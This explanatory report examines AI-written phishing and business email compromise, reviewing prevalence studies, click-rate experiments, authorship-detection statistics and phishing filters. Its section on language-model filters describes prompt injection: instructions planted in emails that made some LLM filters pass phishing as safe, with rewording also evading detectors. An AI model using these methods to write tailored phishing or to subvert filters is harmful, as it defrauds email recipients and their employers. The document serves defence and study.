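Investigators of an influence campaign can compare thousands of texts, but an accounts clerk has one short email and perhaps a few minutes to decide whether it is genuine. The value of a mail filter that flags machine-written messages would depend on how often criminals write with AI and how often everyone else does.

### How much fraudulent email AI writes

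The best measurement comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda, which supplied hundreds of thousands of malicious and unsolicited emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody knows whether people or LLMs wrote most of these emails, but people almost certainly wrote the ones sent before ChatGPT's release, so any of those that a detector flagged as LLM-generated counted as false positives. This gave the researchers a false positive rate for real criminal email, which is more relevant here than a rate for essays or news articles.

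By April 2025, AI had generated at least 51 percent of spam, according to their most precise detector. The figure was only 14 percent for business email compromise, in which the attacker poses as a colleague or supplier, usually to redirect a payment. The email to the clerk is an example of business email compromise.

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* notes that business email compromise requires precision, since the attacker typically asks one senior person for a transfer. A tool for producing text in bulk may be less useful for such targeted emails. Detection errors could also explain part of the gap, because these emails are often short and detectors miss AI-generated text more often when it is short. Both figures cover only emails that Barracuda caught. If AI helps emails get past filters, the AI-generated share of the fraud that reaches inboxes would be higher.

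The emails flagged as AI-generated were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent than the others. Some spam messages seemed to be reworded versions of one another, perhaps to test which wording got through. Barracuda concludes that attackers mostly use AI to refine their emails, not to change their tactics.

These figures are now 20 months old, and AI's share has probably grown, though phishing as a whole may not have. APWG, an industry group, counted 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025 (cited in Francia, Hansen and colleagues, *Engineered Persuasion*, 2026) and 853,244 in the fourth (*Phishing Activity Trends Report, 4th Quarter 2025*). Business email compromise involving wire transfers rose by 136 percent between the third and fourth quarters, but one quarter's increase is poor evidence that AI was responsible.

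### Two popular statistics

Security companies and journalists often repeat that 82.6 percent of phishing emails use AI. The number comes from KnowBe4's *Phishing Threat Trends Report* (2025) and covers emails that the company's product analysed between September 2024 and February 2025. KnowBe4, which sells security training and email filters, does not explain in the report how it identified the use of AI in these emails.

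A press release from KnowBe4 uses the phrase "exhibited some use of AI", which could cover much more than the wording of a message. In one example from the report, criminals had padded an attachment with AI-generated text to confuse security scanners. The 82.6 percent figure is therefore not comparable with Hao and colleagues' estimates. The report also gives 57.9 percent on one page as the share of phishing emails sent from compromised accounts and on another as the increase in such emails, so it needs careful reading.

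The other popular claim, published in Microsoft's 2025 Digital Defense Report, is that 54 percent of people click on AI phishing emails, compared with 12 percent for ordinary ones. Microsoft also warned in the report that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable, according to SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails*. All three numbers almost certainly come from *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which contains the same figures.

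For that experiment, the researchers recruited 101 participants around universities and divided them into four groups. In the group that received a generic phishing email, 12 percent clicked the link. The click rate was 54 percent for emails that AI had tailored using public information about the recipients, 54 percent for emails by human experts, and 56 percent for emails by AI with human help. Emails that suited their readers did much better than the single generic email, whether AI or humans wrote them.

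Each group had only about 25 people, so a result of 54 percent is compatible with a true rate from about 33 to 74 percent. The participants had also agreed to receive targeted marketing emails, which may have made them more likely to click. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on LLM phishing, repeats the numbers but attributes them to "AI-enabled phishing operations", which makes a small experiment sound like a measurement of real crime.

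### How people respond to phishing written by models

Early experiments suggested that people wrote more effective phishing emails than models did. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), a study of 112 participants, emails written by GPT had click rates of 30 to 44 percent, compared with 69 to 79 percent for emails that people had written using a set of rules for deception.

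In *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models*, Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested simulated phishing emails that appeared to come from inside a university with about 9,000 employees. Emails written by an LLM were about as effective overall as those written by communications professionals, and more effective when the email referred to current events. Employees who had entered their login details gave the sender's identity, the relevance of the message and its urgency as reasons.

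The strongest evidence on tailored emails is from Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training:

| Type of email | Recipients | Clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generic, by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by an LLM | 2,165 | 3.7% |
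| Tailored by an LLM | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Tailored by a person | 100 | 24.2% |

Whether a person or an LLM wrote a generic email made almost no difference. Tailoring made a large difference, and a person did it much better than the models, although a single phishing researcher wrote all 100 human-tailored emails. The LLM was cheaper, at about three cents per automated email, whereas the researcher spent up to seven minutes on each one.

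Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring emails with an LLM almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. Everyone who received a tailored email had information about them online, while most people who received a generic one did not. In smaller comparison groups of people who did, generic emails had click rates between 3.3 and 7.6 percent. On the other hand, the university had warned all its staff that a test was coming, and the researchers used fairly small open models. A criminal with a current model and unsuspecting targets might achieve a higher click rate.

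More information did not always help the attacker. People with the most material about them online clicked less than the others, apparently because the models turned long profiles into vaguer emails. Francia and colleagues asked 180 US workers to rate simulated phishing emails that GPT-4o had written with four levels of detail about their jobs. In 1,436 ratings, each extra level raised by 28 percent the odds that a participant would say they would click, so the odds roughly doubled between the lowest level and the highest. But vague details, like wrong ones, made people suspicious. The participants knew the emails were simulated phishing, so their answers show what they found convincing, not what they would do in practice.

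*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) also found that tailored LLM emails aroused less suspicion than real phishing messages. The real messages were less personal, so this comparison again does not separate the effect of AI writing from the effect of tailoring.

The clerk should therefore worry more about an email that mentions the right invoice than about one that sounds like a chatbot. Companies also shouldn't expect training alone to protect them. If an attacker writes to 50 employees who each have a 10 percent chance of clicking, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5 percent. Training that cut the individual rate to 4 percent would reduce this only to 87 percent.

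### From machine authorship to malice

Suppose a company had a perfect detector of AI writing. By Bayes' rule, detecting AI writing in an email would be evidence of fraud only if AI wrote a larger share of fraudulent emails than of honest ones. If AI wrote 14 percent of fraudulent emails and 20 percent of honest ones, the likelihood ratio would be 14/20, or 0.7, so a detection would be slight evidence that the email was honest.

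The 20 percent is an assumption, and the answer changes a great deal with it. The last column shows the ratio if criminals used AI for every email:

| Honest emails written by AI | Ratio if AI writes 14% of fraudulent emails | Ratio if AI writes all of them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14 | 100 |
| 5% | 2.8 | 20 |
| 14% | 1 | 7.1 |
| 20% | 0.7 | 5 |
| 40% | 0.35 | 2.5 |

As with social media posts, AI authorship is a weaker warning sign now that many honest people write with AI. Suppose one in 1,000 emails about payments is fraudulent and AI writes 20 percent of the honest ones. Even if AI wrote every fraudulent one, knowing that an email was AI-written would raise the probability of fraud only from 0.1 to about 0.5 percent. A filter that blocked every AI-written email would stop about 200 honest messages for each fraudulent one. Many of those honest messages might come from foreign suppliers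 who use a chatbot to write in English.

The relevant rate of AI use in honest email is the supposed sender's own. If the finance director uses AI for only 1 percent of emails, the ratio for a perfect detector is 14. But the email to the clerk has only 45 words, and real detectors perform poorly on text that short. Suppose the detector flags 20 percent of AI-written emails and 5 percent of human-written ones. It would then flag 7.1 percent of fraudulent emails and 5.15 percent of the director's real ones, a ratio of about 1.4.

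People, like filters, can mistake signs of AI writing for signs of phishing. Chen and colleagues note that recognising AI writing does not necessarily mean recognising deception, and that even people who recognise phishing may still click. An employee who learns to look for chatbot phrases may also relax when an email has none, even though Hao and colleagues estimate that most business email compromise did not come from AI.

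### Checking an email layer by layer

Three standards help a receiving server check where an email came from. SPF lists the servers that may send mail for a domain, and DKIM verifies the signature on a message. DMARC checks that the domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one in the visible sender address, and lets the domain's owner ask other servers to reject mail that fails. Together they can stop a stranger from using a finance director's exact address.

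Email authentication checks such as DMARC cannot stop a criminal who registers a similar-looking domain or takes over a real account. KnowBe4 reported that attacks sent through legitimate services such as PayPal and QuickBooks rose by 67 percent during 2025 and always passed DMARC. Passing DMARC shows only that the domain is genuine, so the request can still be fraudulent.

**Links and attachments.** A filter can compare links with lists of known malicious addresses, and open attachments on an isolated computer to see what they do. KnowBe4 found that about 55 percent of phishing emails contained a malicious link and 26 percent an attachment. Attackers now vary small details to avoid the lists, and 76.4 percent of the attacks that KnowBe4 saw in 2024 included at least one such variation. Trusting a domain because it is old is also risky. Among attacks that got past Microsoft's filters and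 other email gateways, the average domain was more than ten years old (3,829 days), probably because many came through hijacked accounts and legitimate services.

Some attacks will get through, so a company also has to limit the damage when an employee clicks a malicious link. Czybik and colleagues recommend a second login step for critical services, accounts with no more access than their owners need, and networks divided so that an intruder cannot move freely. These measures work whether a person or a language model wrote the email.

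About a fifth of phishing emails have no link or attachment and rely entirely on persuasion. If such an email gives a clerk a new account number for a payment, the payment system can compare it with the one on file and hold the payment if they differ.

When a clerk receives a request in the finance director's name, the mail system can check whether the address has written to the clerk before, whether replies would go to a different address, and whether the director normally sends such requests. These checks are good at exposing newly created impostor addresses, but a hijacked account may pass them all. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, attackers compromised seven accounts and created inbox rules to hide their activity, aiming to divert payments overseas. Staff spent more than 2,000 hours dealing with the incident.

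An authorship score can help a little in detecting phishing and impersonation. If a colleague who has never used AI suddenly sends several long emails that score as machine-written, someone could check whether that person still controls the account. The score is informative because it can be compared with scores for the sender's earlier emails, but a new writing assistant would produce the same change. A score might also help a security team find reworded messages from one spam campaign, though a shared link or bank account would connect them more reliably.

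Companies should check any email that asks for a payment to a new account, even if it is calm, polite and free of errors. Many filters give too much weight to tone. Chen and colleagues compared phishing messages that two leading detectors both caught with those that only one caught. Urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the messages that one detector missed, and explicit requests for logins or information were also rarer. Conversational wording made no significant difference. A criminal can remove the urgency and keep the request, so a company's rules should require confirmation of any change of bank details, however the email is worded.

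A clerk who receives a suspicious email that appears to come from a director or supplier should call that person on a number already on file. A number in the email may lead to the criminal or to an AI-generated voice, which KnowBe4 found on 77 percent of the callback numbers it examined. A video meeting is no safer if the attacker arranges it. The engineering firm Arup lost about £20 million in 2024 after an emailed invitation led to an online meeting in which deepfake videos impersonated senior finance officials.

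Confirming a request by phone takes a few minutes, which is impractical for every message but reasonable for a large payment. It can also catch a fraud that every earlier check has missed, because an attacker who controls the director's mailbox does not usually control the director's phone. An authorship score adds nothing at this stage, because the clerk should pay only if the director confirms the request, whether or not a chatbot wrote the email.

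### How well phishing detectors work

A phishing detector has to decide whether a message is malicious, not whether AI wrote it. In Czybik and colleagues' study, the university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 simulated emails. By contrast, the filters at Bethany and colleagues' university caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days and missed 934 that led to incidents, a miss rate of about 5 percent. The simulated emails were new and their links were harmless, so a filter that relied on known threats had little to detect. Criminals who tailor each message and use new domains could also evade such a filter.

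Chen and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing five academic and five industrial detectors on human-written and LLM-generated emails. They scored each with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of phishing emails caught, FN the number missed, FP the number of legitimate emails flagged and TN the number passed. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that classifies emails at random scores about 0.

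Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on LLM-generated emails than on human-written ones. SecureNet, the best on human-written emails, scored 0.78 on those and 0.53 on the LLM-generated ones. Only Email Agent scored higher on LLM-generated emails, at 0.27 compared with 0.22. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the two sets of emails came from different collections, so AI writing may not be the only reason for the lower scores.

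Their more controlled tests avoid that problem by comparing three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mostly replaced words with synonyms, and 0.46 when a model could rephrase more freely. For ScamLLM, another academic detector, the score fell from 0.57 to 0.01.

Results also depended on the choice of model. On phishing generated by DeepSeek, SecureNet caught only 7.4 percent and a detector called XGBoost caught 87.8 percent, yet both had an MCC of about 0.20. If the test contained equal numbers of phishing and legitimate emails, SecureNet flagged almost none of the legitimate emails and XGBoost flagged about 72 percent of them. Neither detector would be much use in an office, even though XGBoost's catch rate looks excellent on its own.

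Part of the difficulty is that models also make honest emails more persuasive. Chen and colleagues measured 21 combinations of persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority together with friendliness. In human-written text, phishing scored higher than honest email on all 21. In LLM-generated text, it scored higher on only two, and the differences were small.

Good results on old email collections can be misleading. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) reported 94.26 percent accuracy in a test meant to resemble real use. The legitimate emails came from the energy company Enron in 2001 and 2002, while the phishing emails dated from 2015 to 2024, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising the decade. Because legitimate emails outnumbered phishing emails five to one, a program that flagged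 nothing would have been 83 percent accurate.

### Language models as filters

An LLM can judge whether an email's request makes sense, even if it hasn't seen the same attack before. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25 percent of 363 phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones. There were only 18 legitimate emails, however, so the false positive rate could be as high as 15 percent. Models also did better when the researchers asked whether an email was suspicious than when they asked about its intention.

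Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues (2025), in *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models*, used a larger number of legitimate emails and got weaker results. On 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails, accuracy was 95 percent for GPT-4o, 94 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 88 percent for Grok-3. In a smaller test in which only a tenth of the emails were phishing, between 16 and 66 percent of the emails flagged as phishing were legitimate, depending on the model and the instructions.

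Phishing is rare in most inboxes. In 90 days, Bethany and colleagues' university delivered about 30 million emails and later removed 40,944 as phishing, or roughly one in 740. In one of Hasan and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4 percent of the legitimate English emails. At that rate, it would have flagged about 720,000 legitimate emails at the university. Even if it had caught all the phishing, only about 5 percent of its flags would have been correct. An LLM would make more sense as a second check on the few emails that request a payment or a password.

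When Hasan and colleagues translated the emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi, Claude's average false positive rate rose from 2.4 to 24.1 percent and Grok's from 24.1 to 43.3 percent. A company with foreign suppliers would therefore have to test a filter in those suppliers' languages before relying on it.

An LLM filter also has to read text that the attacker controls, so an email can include instructions to the filter. When researchers added one such instruction to 1,000 phishing emails, Grok-3 passed 12.3 percent of them as safe, GPT-4o 4.2 percent and Claude 1.3 percent, though some of these might have passed without it. Rewording was sometimes more effective. Claude missed 12.7 percent of phishing emails that a model had made more professional, but only 2.9 percent when the researchers added instructions to those emails, perhaps because the instructions looked suspicious.

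These models are all old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes. A sensible design would still treat the email only as evidence and prevent the filter from approving payments or releasing messages that other checks have blocked.

### Scams that unfold over a conversation

Some scams start with a harmless message and ask for money only after days of friendly conversation. A filter that judges each message separately may find nothing wrong until the victim trusts the sender. Chen and colleagues compared LLM-generated emails with scripts for *vishing* (voice phishing). In the longer vishing conversations, appeals to authority and friendliness were strong from the start. Offers of help became more common, and their score rose from 0.24 in the first malicious turn to 0.61 in the sixth. The scripts and emails came from different datasets, so the comparison can't show that conversation itself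 caused the difference between them.

Chen and colleagues also describe an experiment in which an AI system held live phone conversations with people. About half of them gave away sensitive information, and a third did so despite a clear warning. General advice to be careful may therefore not be enough against a convincing caller.

A defence needs to consider the conversation as a whole and intervene when the other party asks for money, a login code or remote access to a computer. Without having to decide whether a caller is a machine, a bank could delay a first payment to a new recipient, and a help desk could refuse to reset a password until it has called the employee back.

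A long written exchange gives an authorship detector more text, and the detector's result may matter if the other person claims to be writing every message personally. It matters less in a customer support chat, because honest companies use bots too. A phone call may produce no text, and a transcript would contain the transcription software's punctuation and possibly its mistakes. If someone who sounds like the finance director calls to ask why an invoice is unpaid, the clerk should hang up and call the director back on the number on file.
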